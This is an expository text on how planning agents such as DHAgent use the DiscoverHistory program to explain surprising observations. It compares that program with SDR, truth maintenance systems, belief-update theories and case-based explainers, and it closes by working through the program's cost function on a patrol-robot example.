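A limit of seven also means that the program misses a true explanation that takes eight refinements, and the agent can't tell this apart from a case in which no explanation exists. *Learning Models for Predicting Surprising Events* acknowledges that computational constraints may prevent the program from finding an explanation that exists.

### How DHAgent uses the result

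DiscoverHistory only produces explanations. To test whether these explanations help, Molineaux and colleagues built DHAgent, a fairly simple agent that plans, acts and calls DiscoverHistory when something goes wrong. It plans with a version of SHOP2, a program that breaks a task into smaller and smaller tasks until only executable actions remain. This version can also predict the events that an action will trigger.

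DHAgent receives a set of tasks and an initial observation, and plans under the closed-world assumption. It follows the plan as long as its growing history stays consistent, and calls DiscoverHistory when an observation contradicts that history.

The search may return several explanations of equal length, in which case DHAgent takes the first. It infers the current state by assuming that explanation is true, then makes a new plan from that state. For the rover at L0, the new plan begins with digging. The pit stays in the history after the rover has left, so when the agent later considers a route through L0, it can predict the trouble and choose another route.

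Predicting events can reveal opportunities as well as dangers. In the rover world, a rover that enters a sandy location gets covered in sand, and wind blows the sand off. An agent that has inferred wind at a nearby location could send a sand-covered rover there to be cleaned, although the wind might confuse the rover's compass.

DHAgent plans for exactly one possible world at a time. Even after a surprise, it assumes that every hidden fact is false unless its explanation includes that fact, so a rover that has found a pit at L0 still assumes that the other 35 locations have none.

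When the search finds no explanation, DHAgent abandons its history and starts a new one that begins with the latest observation. If it kept the old history, the unexplained contradiction would remain, and the search would fail again after every action. But restarting erases everything the agent had inferred. A rover that had located three pits would go back to assuming there are none, and could drive into one of them again. The 2015 version of the agent instead keeps its existing explanations when a search fails.

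### The experiment with rovers and satellites

Molineaux and colleagues adapted both of their test worlds from earlier planning competitions and added the hidden hazards. According to *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (2011), the Mars Exploration Rover missions, which included Opportunity, inspired the original Rovers problems, and the scheduling of satellite observations inspired the Satellite problems.

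Some of these hazards interfere with each other. A rover covered in sand can neither recharge nor observe its own location. If its compass is also faulty, it may drive the wrong way without any sign of a problem until wind clears the sand. By then the cause lies several actions back, so an agent that examined only its latest action would miss it. In the satellite world, a supernova can damage a sensitive instrument that points towards it, a motor fault delays a satellite's turn to a new target, and a leak quickly drains its fuel, after which the satellite can achieve nothing more.

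DHAgent was the explaining agent in the comparison with replanning alone, and the percentages from that comparison are based on fairly small numbers of goals. Each of the 25 rover problems had three rovers with one destination each, for a total of 75 goals. DHAgent achieved 59 of them, and its copy without explanation achieved 49. The 25 satellite problems had eight goals each, for a total of 200. DHAgent achieved 152 of them, and the copy achieved 105.

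Explanation reduced the number of missed goals from 26 to 16 in the rover world and from 95 to 48 in the satellite world. Both agents attempted the same problems, and a paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.001 for the rovers and less than 0.001 for the satellites, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

It's hard to say how much room for improvement remained, because some of the missed goals may have been impossible for any agent to achieve, for instance after a fuel leak. The experiment didn't include an agent with full knowledge of the hidden facts, which would have shown how many goals were impossible.

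Molineaux and colleagues also ran the rover problems at four levels of difficulty, setting the probability of each hazard at each location to 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. With 36 locations and three kinds of hazard, the grid has about 11 hazards on average at a probability of 0.1 and about 32 at 0.3. Every rover had to cross at least three locations. The chance that three given locations contain at least one hazard is about 61% at a probability of 0.1 and 96% at 0.3.

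| Probability of each hazard | Average number of hazards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Both agents achieved every goal |
| 0.1 | 10.8 | DHAgent did significantly better |
| 0.2 | 21.6 | DHAgent did significantly better |
| 0.3 | 32.4 | DHAgent did significantly better, achieving goals 50% more often |

More hazards hurt DHAgent too, because it starts with the same optimistic assumptions as its copy and is just as likely to drive into the first pit. Explanation can help only after that, when the agent has to get out and choose the rest of its route.

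The experiment measured only goals achieved, not whether the explanations were true, so a wrong explanation that happened to lead to a working plan would have counted as a success. When Molineaux and Aha tested the 2015 version, they did compare its explanations with what had happened. The 2012 results also don't show how much the limit of seven refinements mattered, because every run used it.

The experiment also did not test whether explanation helps an agent choose better goals. DHAgent received its tasks at the start and kept them throughout. When a rover dug itself out of a pit, it did so to reach the destination it already had, so the improvement was in the agent's replanning. The full goal-driven autonomy cycle also requires an agent that can change its goals. Molineaux and Aha describe a later version of ARTUE that does this, explaining anomalies with DiscoverHistory and then using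 separate rules to form new goals.

### Why no rival program took part

The closest existing program was SDR (Sample, Determinize, Replan). Molineaux and colleagues considered it similar in aim to their own but left it out of the test because it couldn't represent events that happen automatically. They also wrote that it didn't support worlds in which no plan is guaranteed to succeed.

*Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) illustrates SDR with a 4 × 4 grid that an agent has to cross from corner to corner. Two monsters called Wumpuses block the way, each in one of two possible squares, so there are four possible worlds. The agent can't see a Wumpus, but it can smell one from an adjacent square. SDR picks one of the four worlds and plans on the assumption that the agent will smell what it would smell in that world. If what the agent smells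 contradicts this, SDR rules that world out, picks another and plans again.

In the Wumpus grid, the agent may enter a square only if it knows that the square is safe. To find out, SDR works backwards through the agent's actions and observations until the question is about the initial state, then checks it against what the agent knew at the start. DiscoverHistory also traces a present problem back to the initial state, but it constructs a complete account of what happened, whereas SDR only determines whether a particular fact is certain. That is enough in the Wumpus grid, because nothing changes except through the agent's own actions. In a world where one hidden event sets off another, the agent also has to know which events took place and when.

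Molineaux and colleagues saw another advantage in DHAgent's faster reactions. By their account, SDR replans only when it reaches an action whose preconditions it can't confirm, so it may carry out several steps of a plan that is already wrong. DHAgent replans as soon as an observation contradicts its history. The difference looks smaller in Brafman and Shani's 2014 description of SDR, where the basic version also abandons its plan when an observation contradicts the world it picked.

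A limited comparison with SDR might have been possible, because SDR accepts actions with conditional effects. A modeller could replace the pit event with a rule that driving east takes the rover to L1 only if there is no pit at L0. Molineaux and Aha later acknowledged that the tasks in their 2014 experiments, which involved only one unknown event per world, could be written this way. The 2012 worlds would have been harder to convert because their hazards interact, but a simpler version with only pits could have shown how DHAgent compares with a program that considers several possible worlds. Brafman and Shani later tested SDR on problems with dead ends, where a wrong move can put the goal out of reach.

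Molineaux's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding What May Have Happened in Dynamic, Partially Observable Environments* (2017), returned to both programs. The announcement of its defence by George Mason University (2017) lists an analysis of how efficiently two implementations of DiscoverHistory run. It also describes DHAgent as more reliable at achieving goals than existing agents. The 2012 experiment could not support that claim, because it compared DHAgent only with a version of DHAgent that lacked explanations.

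## Assuming facts and events that were never observed

An agent whose domain model is correct and contains only deterministic events would never be surprised if it knew the whole initial state and everything other agents did. Such an agent is therefore surprised only when it doesn't know something about the initial state or other agents' actions. To explain the surprise, it has to assume what it doesn't know, as DiscoverHistory did when it assumed there was a pit under the rover.

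### Defaults, hidden facts and other agents' actions

An agent starts with a default value for each proposition and accepts it without evidence until something contradicts it. Under the closed-world assumption, the default is always "false". Molineaux and Aha let the modeller choose a default for each proposition, such as "no route" for the route a person is walking. An explanation can depart from the defaults by assuming that a hidden fact had another value from the start, or that another agent has since done something unseen.

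In the test world, a robot carries equipment for an army patrol. In one example, the robot expects a team member to be at the starting location, but a position report places that person along a route. The program considers assuming either a fact, that the person may have been on the route from the start, or an event, that the person may have walked away between the last two observations. It chooses the second explanation. It leaves the destination unspecified because no observation has revealed it yet, and infers that the other two patrol members must have seen the person leave.

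The program has to find a cause for an event, but it doesn't have to explain why the person walked off. The domain model specifies exactly when an event such as a draught happens, so a draught without a trigger contradicts the model. For a colleague opening a window, the model specifies only when this is possible, so the colleague could do it now or in an hour without contradicting the model. An initial fact needs no cause either, because it predates the history.

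This difference also makes explanations informative. If events needed no cause, the program could assume a draught whenever a door shut, without inferring anything about the window. Exogenous actions weaken this constraint somewhat, because a model with many people who can do many things can explain almost any observation.

### The argument for optimism

Molineaux and colleagues defend DHAgent's optimistic defaults by arguing that planning for every possible world is intractable, hazards are rare, and a rover that expected pits everywhere might never move.

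The claim about intractability is clearly right. With 36 locations and three kinds of hazard, the rover grid has 108 hidden facts and 2¹⁰⁸ possible worlds, or about 3 × 10³². But an agent that can't plan for all of these worlds could still plan for a few, and most of the differences between worlds don't affect any one plan. A route through three locations depends on only nine of the hidden facts, which allow 512 combinations.

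The rarity of hazards only partly justifies assuming there are none. DHAgent plans for a grid with no hazards, but when each hazard has a probability of 0.1, the chance of such a grid is about 1 in 87,000. That is still more likely than any other single arrangement of hazards, and each default is right nine times out of ten. The agent only needs the defaults along its route to be right, but even at this probability most routes contain at least one hazard. Assuming no hazards worked fairly well in this environment mainly because the rover could usually withstand its mistakes.

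If a hazard is present more often than not, the modeller should make "present" the default. Hazards that cluster are harder to handle. The test worlds placed each hazard independently, so finding one pit gave the rover no information about the next location. On real terrain, three pits in a row would be a good reason to expect a fourth, but DHAgent would still assume that the next location was firm.

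An agent that treats every suspected pit as real might never move, but an agent can also suspect a pit and proceed carefully, as Opportunity's operators did when they switched to short drives with slip checks. The experiments didn't test this cautious approach. They compared DHAgent only with an equally optimistic agent, so the results show that explanation helps an optimistic agent, but not that optimism is better than caution.

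### When the first mistake is fatal

An agent can revise a wrong assumption only if it survives the consequences. A rover can dig itself out of a pit, but a satellite that has lost its fuel cannot recover, even if it correctly explains the leak.

Even rare hazards become likely over a long mission. If 1% of locations contain a fatal hazard, a rover that crosses 100 of them has only a 37% chance of surviving. Whether to ignore a hazard therefore depends on its cost as well as its probability. As a rough rule, ignoring it makes sense if

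p × L < c,

where p is the probability of the hazard, L is the loss if it strikes, and c is the cost of guarding against it. For a pit, L is the energy needed for digging. For a fatal hazard, L includes every goal the agent could still have achieved.

CIRCA, a real-time control system that Molineaux and colleagues discuss, takes the cautious approach. Its planner receives a description of a failure state and the changes that could lead there, including changes outside its control and how quickly they can happen. It then uses formal verification to check that its plan can never reach failure. The check covers only dangers the modeller has described, and sometimes no plan can pass it. If any location might contain a fatal pit and the rover can't detect pits, the only safe plan is to stay where it is.

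A modeller could combine the two approaches by choosing cautious defaults for fatal hazards and optimistic ones for the rest. However, DiscoverHistory uses the same defaults for planning and explanation. If the default were that every location has a deep crevasse, the program could explain a failed drive by a crevasse without making any assumption, and would tend to prefer that explanation to more likely ones. A place can be worth avoiding even if it's probably safe, so a cautious agent would need separate defaults for planning and explanation.

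### Tracking what depends on each assumption

When an agent withdraws an assumption, it also has to withdraw whatever it concluded from it. Programs called truth maintenance systems keep the records needed for this. Early ones, such as the one Jon Doyle published in 1979, maintained a single consistent set of beliefs. In *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) described a system that can work with several incompatible sets at once. He had been working on programs that find faults in electronic circuits, and such programs constantly have to compare explanations that can't all be true.

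In de Kleer's design, a problem solver makes the inferences and the truth maintenance system records them. The system uses the following concepts:

- An assumption is a decision to accept something without deriving it.
- A justification records one inference, from certain statements to another.
- An environment is a set of assumptions.
- A nogood is an environment that leads to a contradiction.
- The label of a statement lists the smallest consistent environments from which the statement follows.

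Suppose a rover has failed to move, and a sensor reports that its drive motor is drawing a normal current. The problem solver considers three assumptions:

- P: there is a pit under the rover.
- M: the motor has failed.
- S: the current sensor is accurate.

P and M each imply that the rover can't move, so the label of that conclusion is {P}, {M}. Given the normal reading, S implies that the motor is running, which contradicts M, so the system records {M, S} as a nogood. Three assumptions allow 2³ = 8 environments, and this nogood eliminates two of them, {M, S} and {P, M, S}.

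Next, the problem solver infers that if the rover can't move although its motor is running, something outside the motor must be holding it. To find the label of this conclusion, the system combines each environment for "the rover can't move" with each environment for "the motor is running". This gives {P, S} and {M, S}. The system discards {M, S} because it's a nogood, which leaves {P, S}.

| Statement | Label |
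|---|---|
| The rover can't move | {P}, {M} |
| The motor is running | {S} |
| Something outside the motor is holding the rover | {P, S} |

The label of "the rover can't move" serves as a list of candidate explanations. It leaves out {P, M} because either assumption is enough alone, although the rover could have both problems. If the agent trusts the sensor, only the pit remains. If it later discovers that the sensor is faulty, the motor failure becomes a candidate again, and the system doesn't have to recompute anything. To test whether a statement holds under a given set of assumptions, the system only has to check whether that set contains one of the environments in the statement's label.

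A system that keeps only one consistent set of beliefs would have to give up either M or S as soon as they contradicted each other. De Kleer considers this overzealous. The contradiction shows only that M and S can't both be true, and it may still be useful to work out what follows from each separately.

Keeping records also avoids repeated work. De Kleer gives a puzzle with three variables, each with two possible values, where each value requires a long calculation. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 calculations, and ordinary backtracking takes 14. Recording the results reduces this to six, one for each value of each variable.

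With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ environments, but de Kleer considered the system practical even for 1,000 assumptions. The system stores only the smallest environments, and one small nogood eliminates every larger environment that contains it. He argued that it's hard to construct a problem that forces the system to consider all 2ⁿ. However, the number of environments can still grow exponentially when the system explains a long history. If ten failures occurred and each has two possible causes of its own, the statement that all ten occurred has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments in its label.

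Histories raise another difficulty for de Kleer's basic system, in which whatever follows from a set of assumptions also follows from any larger consistent set. But a robot that expects an open door to stay open has to expect it to shut if it also assumes that someone has opened the window. To represent this, the system would need a separate explicit assumption for each interval that nothing disturbed the door, so the number of assumptions would grow with the length of the history.

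### Keeping one explanation or several

An agent uses the least memory when it keeps only its best estimate of the current state and forgets how it arrived there. Kurien and Nayak (2000), in *Back to the Future for Consistency-based Trajectory Tracking*, show how this can go wrong. Their example resembles a problem with Livingstone, a diagnosis program that tracked a small number of likely states and flew on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft in 1999.

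In the example, a control unit operates two valves. The unit fails when the spacecraft switches it on, but no sensor reveals this. The program keeps only the most likely state, in which the unit is working. It then commands the valves to open and assumes that they have. When it starts a pump, it observes pressure at the pump but no flow beyond the valves. A failure of the control unit at this point wouldn't explain that, because valves that were already open would stay open. The only remaining explanation is that both valves closed by themselves at the same moment. With ten valves, the program would have to conclude that all ten had done so.

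Kurien and Nayak's own program, L2, keeps a history and can revise it. It finds that the control unit and the first valve can't both have worked normally, and neither can the control unit and the second valve. These conflicts play the same role as de Kleer's nogoods. The simplest way to resolve both is to assume that the control unit failed at the start. DiscoverHistory could make the same kind of correction because it also keeps its history, even though DHAgent adopts only one explanation at a time.

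This can take little memory. L2 used 2,933 logical clauses to represent a 59-component plant for making rocket fuel on Mars, and added an average of 36 clauses per time step. It saved space by adding only the parts of the model that each command affected and by discarding old observations. It could therefore accept a history that contradicted an observation it had discarded, until a new observation ruled that history out.

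The delay depended on how the failures were related. L2 took 0.19 seconds to find eight explanations for a failure that became visible at step 27. When an unrelated failure followed at step 32, L2 re-examined the whole history in 0.08 seconds because it had stored the earlier conflicts. But when the same failure occurred four times, with repairs in between, L2 took 174 seconds to generate 2,694 candidates for the fourth and another 33 seconds to eliminate all but eight. Each new failure involved the same components as the earlier ones, so L2 couldn't treat them as separate problems. These times were measured on a computer from the year 2000, but the growth was exponential, so faster hardware would only postpone the problem.

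Molineaux and Aha used the patrol world to measure how much computation it takes to keep several explanations. They compared DiscoverHistory, which revised a single explanation, with a program that kept up to 10 or 30 at once. After each observation, that program extended every explanation with every action that could have happened, then discarded the extended explanations that didn't fit the observation.

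| Explanations kept | Seconds per observation | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1, revised when necessary | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Up to 10 | 45.2 | 94.0 |
| Up to 30 | 176.1 | 425.6 |

New observations arrived every 45.5 seconds on average. With a limit of ten explanations, the robot would have had almost no time left for planning, and with a limit of 30, nearly four new observations would have arrived while it was still processing one. Without a limit, the program always ran out of memory. Because the program chose at random which explanations to keep, a low limit could leave it with none that fitted, as eventually happened in some of the runs with ten.

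This comparison exaggerates how much keeping alternative explanations slows a program, because the two programs also searched differently. DiscoverHistory worked backwards from a contradiction, while its competitor worked forwards through every possible action. Molineaux and Aha attribute the difference in speed largely to the number of possible actions. A program that worked backwards and kept its best three explanations might take much less time.

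An agent that keeps only one explanation needs little computation until an observation refutes it, but each time that happens it has to search again. Until then, it also doesn't know that there was a serious alternative. An agent that keeps both the pit and the motor failure as explanations can look for a test that distinguishes them before it uses energy on digging. De Kleer's circuit programs used alternatives this way to choose the most informative measurement. If no test is available and both explanations call for the same action, keeping both brings little benefit.

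### Was the belief wrong, or did the world change?

Logicians distinguish belief revision, in which an agent corrects a mistaken belief about a world that has stayed the same, from belief update, in which it changes a belief because the world has changed. Assuming a different initial fact is a kind of revision, and assuming an exogenous action is a kind of update. For example, a robot that finds a door blown shut might conclude that the window was open all along, or that someone has just opened the window.

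In *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update*, Boutilier treats update as explanation followed by prediction. When an agent observes something new, it looks for the most plausible event that could have caused it, then works out what else that event would have changed. Boutilier's events need no trigger, so they are closer to exogenous actions than to the automatic events in DiscoverHistory.

Suppose an agent expects a truck at a warehouse, but it hasn't arrived. Snow on Route 1 or a breakdown could explain the delay. If snow is more plausible, the agent should also expect delays for two other trucks that use the same road. If one of them arrives on time, snow is no longer a plausible explanation, and the agent has no reason to expect the other to be late.

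Formally, let w be a world that the agent considers possible, e(w) the set of worlds that event e could lead to from w, and ‖O‖ the set of worlds in which the observation O is true. The explanations of O in w are the most plausible events for which

e(w) ∩ ‖O‖ ≠ ∅,

that is, those that could have made O true. The agent then considers possible all the worlds in e(w) ∩ ‖O‖ for those events. It repeats this for every w it started with.

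Different starting worlds can therefore lead to different explanations. In Boutilier's example, a database records that Fred earns $40,000 and works in either Purchasing or Finance. His salary then rises to $50,000. The most plausible cause is an ordinary raise if he works in Purchasing, but a promotion if he works in Finance. The database then implies that if Fred works in Finance, his rank has gone up too. DHAgent would have assumed one department from the start and found only one of these explanations.

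Boutilier shows that his method satisfies the standard rules for update, which Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed in 1991, if it meets two further conditions. The most plausible event must always be that nothing happened, and every observation must have some possible explanation. He doubts both conditions, because the first may be unreasonable in a world that changes constantly and the second can require a "miracle", an extremely implausible event that could lead to any world.

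He argues that an agent should sometimes revise its earlier beliefs instead. If salaries in Finance can't exceed $80,000 and Fred's rises to $90,000, the sensible conclusion is that Fred works in Purchasing. The same may apply if such a salary is merely very unlikely in Finance.

*Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2011) shows how to make such a revision when the agent has acted in the meantime. An agent believes that it's holding litmus paper, which turns red in acid and blue in a base. It dips the paper into a beaker of unknown liquid, and the paper stays white. If the agent first predicts the effect of dipping and then revises that prediction to fit the white paper, it may conclude that it's holding white litmus paper, even though litmus paper can't still be white after dipping.

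Their solution is to revise the initial belief and then replay the action. Let κ be the agent's initial set of possible states, A the action, α the set of states that fit the observation, and α⁻¹(A) the set of initial states from which A leads to α. Writing ∗ for revision and ⋄ for the effect of an action, the new belief is

(κ ∗ α⁻¹(A)) ⋄ A.

For the white paper, α⁻¹(A) contains only states in which the paper was never litmus paper. The agent therefore concludes that it was holding ordinary paper all along, and that it still doesn't know what is in the beaker. DiscoverHistory similarly assumes a pit in the initial state and then works out which events would have followed.

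Hunter and Delgrande rule out hidden exogenous actions, so in their main account a mistaken belief can only come from a mistake about the initial state. They allow observations to be wrong, and when observations conflict, their method discards the less reliable ones. DiscoverHistory never discards an observation, so a single false reading could make it assume a pit that doesn't exist or an action that never happened, unless the modeller has included sensor faults among the hidden facts.

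## Choosing between rival explanations

A surprising observation usually fits more than one history. The robot that found its door shut again could infer that a colleague shut it by hand, or that a colleague opened a window and a draught shut it. Both are plausible, so the robot needs another rule to choose between them.

### Fewest changes and fewest assumptions

The 2012 version of DiscoverHistory returns the explanations that take the fewest refinements to reach. If it could represent a colleague's actions, it would return the explanation that the colleague shut the door by hand, because this adds one occurrence to the history, whereas the window and the draught add two. Counting assumptions instead gives a tie, because the draught follows from the open window and each history therefore needs only one assumption.

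Suppose the robot then opens the door twice more and finds it shut both times. If a colleague is shutting it by hand, the robot has to assume three actions, but someone opening a window once would still explain all three closings. An agent that counts assumptions over its whole history would choose the window explanation, while one that counts only the assumptions it adds after the latest surprise would keep blaming the colleague.

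Both ways of counting rely on the idea that simpler explanations are more likely. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang (2024), in *Reasoning about unpredicted change and explicit time*, work out when this holds for changes that the agent had no reason to expect. Suppose a fact has probability ε of changing in any one time step. The probability that it changes at least once in n steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ,

which is close to nε as long as nε is small. With ε = 0.001 and n = 10, one such change has a probability of about 1%, and two independent changes have a probability of about 0.01%. An explanation with one change is then a hundred times likelier than an explanation with two. With ε = 0.2, the probabilities are 89% and 80%, and counting changes is almost useless. Even an explanation with no changes can then be wrong. If an office light is on in the morning and on again in the evening, the simplest history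 is that nobody touched the switch, but somebody probably did.

Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang call an explanation minimal if none of its changes can be left out, however many it contains. In one of their examples, two minimal explanations contain a single change each, and a third contains two changes, neither of which is enough alone. If all the facts involved are equally unlikely to change, the probabilities of the three explanations are about 2/3, 1/3 and almost zero. Counting changes would have correctly ranked the third explanation last, but it would have tied the first two, which differ only in the length of time in which the change could have happened.

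### When the change happened

The Yale shooting problem shows why the timing of changes became an issue. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a living person. The obvious prediction is that the person dies. But according to *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), early programs that minimised change also accepted a history in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the person survives. Each history contains one departure from the rule that things stay as they are, so minimising change did not favour either one.

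In 1988, Yoav Shoham proposed preferring histories in which changes happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer for the gun, because the shot comes after the wait, but it fails on other examples. If a driver parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening, the rule implies that it disappeared just before the driver came back, even though there is no evidence that it disappeared then.

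According to Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, researchers now tend to exclude uncaused changes instead of minimising change in general. DiscoverHistory also excludes them. It would reject outright a history in which a gun unloaded itself, because that event has no proximate cause. It only needs to rank the histories in which every event has a cause.

To rank them, the 2015 version partly uses time. Molineaux and Aha assume that a recent mistake is likelier than an old one, because the agent might already have noticed the old one. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang have an example that points the other way. At 6:00 someone learns that a cat called Albert is asleep in the house, and at 6:15 that another cat, Bart, is asleep there too. At 6:20 there is a cat in the garden, too far away to recognise. Albert has had 20 minutes to get out and Bart only five, so if εₐ and ε_b are their chances of leaving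 in any one minute, the probability that it's Albert is about

20εₐ / (20εₐ + 5ε_b).

If the cats are equally restless, this is 4/5. If Bart is four times as likely as Albert to leave in any given minute, it falls to 1/2.

An old mistake is less likely than a recent one only if the agent had a chance to notice it. If every observation since the mistake had probability q of exposing it, the chance that it is still hidden after n observations is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.2 and n = 10, this is about 11%, so it makes sense to penalise an old mistake. If no sensor could have detected it, q is zero and there is no reason to penalise it. For example, nobody checked on Albert after 6:00, so the long gap makes it more likely that he left. A rule that penalises age regardless of what the agent could observe will therefore do badly with facts that stay hidden for a long time.

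### Explanations that serve a purpose

In everyday life, people rarely compare explanations by counting. The champion racehorse Swale was found dead soon after winning an important race, and the first news reports were compatible with almost any cause of death. People trying to explain it often started from another death they remembered. One person thought of Jim Fixx, a runner with a hereditary heart defect who died from the exertion of jogging. Horses don't jog for recreation, but replacing jogging with racing gives a reasonable hypothesis, that Swale had a hereditary heart defect and died from the exertion of racing.

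SWALE, a program named after the horse, works in the same way. *Abduction, Experience, and Goals* (Leake, 1995) describes how it first characterises what needs explaining, then retrieves the explanation of a similar case from its memory, checks whether that explanation fits, and adapts the parts that don't. One case it retrieved was that of the singer Janis Joplin, who turned to recreational drugs under the stress of stardom and died of an accidental overdose. SWALE kept the overdose, dropped the stress and the recreational use, and searched for a reason a racehorse would have drugs in its body. Its stored knowledge included the fact that people sometimes give racehorses performance-enhancing drugs, so it proposed an accidental overdose of those.

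Leake has two objections to ranking explanations by the number of assumptions. First, two commonplace assumptions may be more likely than one unusual one. Second, counting assumptions only ranks the explanations, so the top-ranked one may still be poor. This matters because everyday events have far too many possible explanations for a program to compare them all, so it needs a criterion for when an explanation is good enough to stop searching.

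ACCEPTER, a successor to SWALE, gives most weight to how closely a case resembles one that it has already explained. It then compares each assumption and each step of the reasoning with stereotypes of how things usually go. It counts assumptions only to break a tie. This method doesn't require exact probabilities or a perfect domain model, and an old case can contain useful information that nobody wrote into the rules. If a car breaks down with the same symptoms as before, the previous cause is a good first guess even if the program has no information that the fault is specific to that type of engine. But the method needs a stock of explained cases, and a wrong explanation in that stock could lead to another wrong explanation.

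Leake's more radical claim is that the most plausible explanation isn't always the best one. He gives four explanations for why John broke into a cash machine:

- John needed money to repay a loan shark.
- John believed that cash machines were easier to rob than banks.
- Mark was meant to do it but fell ill.
- The bank had removed its security camera for repair.

All four explanations could be true at once. A childhood friend who wonders why John turned to crime needs to hear about the loan shark, and a bank officer who wonders how the robbery succeeded needs to hear about the camera. In Leake's view, an explanation of an anomaly has to show both why the event happened and why the explainer expected something else. If the bank officer had assumed that the machine was always under camera surveillance, the missing camera explains both.

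The quality of an explanation depends on the task it is used for. Leake (1991), in *Goal-Based Explanation Evaluation*, criticised theories that judge all explanations by the same standard, and *Task-Based Criteria for Judging Explanations* distinguishes eight main classes of reasons for explaining a novel event. ACCEPTER has criteria for six tasks: resolving an anomaly, predicting, preventing, repairing, assigning blame and assigning responsibility. Knowing that a brand of car often breaks down is enough for someone choosing a car, but a mechanic needs to know which part has failed. A driver who knows only that the car sometimes won't start after a cold night can prevent the problem by parking it in the garage.

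DiscoverHistory has no such criterion. It gives a rover a complete history even when the rover only needs to decide whether to dig, although the 2015 version can leave some details of that history open.

### Leaving details open

In the patrol world that Molineaux and Aha used for testing, people can walk to many places by many routes. If there were ten destinations and five routes, a program that filled in every detail would need 50 copies of the history to record that someone had left. The new DiscoverHistory makes one copy and leaves the destination and route as unbound variables, which have no values yet. An explanation is now a triple (O, R, C), where O is the set of occurrences, R is their order, and C is a set of constraints on the variables, such as "the destination is not the starting location".

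A history with unbound variables can be good enough to return. Each variable must have at least one possible value that satisfies the constraints, and any remaining clash must be removable by a suitable choice of values. The program can fill in the values later, when new observations reveal them.

Two new refinements go with this. The program can bind a variable, giving it one value throughout the history so that two occurrences agree. It can also settle the order of two occurrences. If o clashes with o′ only when o comes first, and the history doesn't establish that order, the program can place o′ first. The existing refinement for adding events now also covers other agents' actions, and it specifies only the details needed to remove the inconsistency.

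The 2012 version picked inconsistencies arbitrarily, but the 2015 version follows a set order. It starts with inconsistencies that have only one possible repair, which create no extra copies, or no possible repair, which let it abandon the history immediately. Next it picks those that involve the assumption it added most recently, then those that involve the latest event. Inconsistencies that a choice of values could remove come last. Within each group, it picks one with the fewest possible repairs.

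This order is meant to give the program, as early as possible, a consistent assumption with a definite place among the observations. The program can then use event projection, in which it runs the domain model forward from the assumption and adds every event that must follow. If someone opened a window while the door was open, projection adds the draught and everything the draught causes, so the program doesn't have to search for these events. The 2012 version added such events only after a history had no inconsistencies left.

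The search is now best-first, so the program scores each candidate, with lower scores being better, and always continues with the lowest. It stops at the first plausible explanation and returns only that one.

### What the program charges for

The cost of a candidate is the sum of five terms.

| Term | What it counts | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Observations between the earliest occurrence added in this search and the present | 1 |
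| Precedence ambiguity | Observations whose order relative to an event or action is still undecided | 1 |
| Assumptions | Other agents' actions and initial facts that the program has assumed | 10 |
| Depth | Steps taken in the search | 1 |
| Event load | Events that the program has hypothesised | 6 |

In the cost function, age, precedence ambiguity and assumptions are meant to measure plausibility, and the other two terms are meant to make the search efficient. The event load excludes events that the program adds by projection. Molineaux and Aha used the weights 10 and 6 because they gave age, assumptions and event load similar ranges in the patrol world. They say that the cost function needs more investigation and that the best weights may differ between domains.

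Depth and event load are meant only to speed up the search, but they can also determine which explanation the agent believes. In the door example, the explanation that a colleague shut the door by hand has a penalty of 11, made up of 10 for the assumption and 1 for the step. To reach the open window, the program has to work backwards from the door. It first hypothesises a draught, which adds 7, and then someone who opened the window, which adds 11, for a total of 18. Both explanations need one assumption and are equally recent, but the program would choose the colleague because the window takes longer to find.

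The age term can outweigh the preference for few assumptions. In Kurien and Nayak's spacecraft example, an agent could blame one old, unnoticed failure of the control unit or two separate valve failures. Ignoring depth and event load, the cost function assigns the control unit failure 10 plus its age, and two recent valve failures a total of 20. If the unit failed more than ten observations ago, the agent will therefore blame the valves, even though two separate failures would be a coincidence. The age penalty is unjustified here because the agent could not have noticed the control unit failure earlier.

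A modeller could reduce such errors by giving each kind of assumption its own penalty. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang mention an early proposal by Erik Sandewall to give higher penalties to facts that are less likely to change unexpectedly. Their own method also accounts for how long each fact has had to change. DiscoverHistory gives an assumed pit the same penalty as an assumed meteorite strike.

### The soldier who walked away

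Molineaux and Aha show how the costs work with the example of the patrol member who unexpectedly left the starting location. *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member*, by Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, describes the wider project, in which the robot assists a squad on a surveillance mission. The robot's first three observations are unsurprising, but the fourth places the patrol member at an unnamed location somewhere along route 1.

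This contradicts the robot's history because both the reported location and the reported route have changed. The program first repairs the location in the only way possible, by adding an event in which the robot receives an update from the soldier's GPS transponder. In the domain model, such an update occurs whenever the soldier's true position or route differs from the last report. Because the program assumes by default that people are on no route, it must then explain how the soldier came to be on one. It creates three candidates, leaving the name of the route open for now.

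| Candidate | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The soldier walked away at some point after the first observation | 2 (order undecided) + 10 (assumption) + 2 (depth) + 6 (event) | 20 |
| The soldier was on a route from the start | 3 (age) + 10 (assumption) + 2 (depth) + 6 (event) | 21 |
| The soldier is on no route | 2 (depth) + 6 (event) | 8 |

One candidate has the lowest cost because it assumes nothing. It fills in the blank with "no route", which agrees with the default, so the program doesn't have to explain why the soldier left. But the GPS update would then have reported no route, whereas the fourth observation reports route 1. The candidate also leaves the soldier's change of location unexplained. It has removed one inconsistency but still contains others, and its cost covers only the repairs made so far.

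The search always takes the candidate with the lowest cost, so it continues with this one first. To repair it, the program could add a second GPS update that does report route 1, which would raise the cost to 15. It would then have to assume that the soldier had started walking between the two updates, raising the cost to at least 26. The candidates with costs of 20 and 21 would then be better.

The explanation that the soldier was on a route from the start fails for a different reason. The robot saw the soldier at the starting location in its first observation, and its third observation still reported no route. If the soldier had been on a route all along, the transponder would have had to report it before the third observation. For much the same reason, the window in the door example could not have been open from the start.

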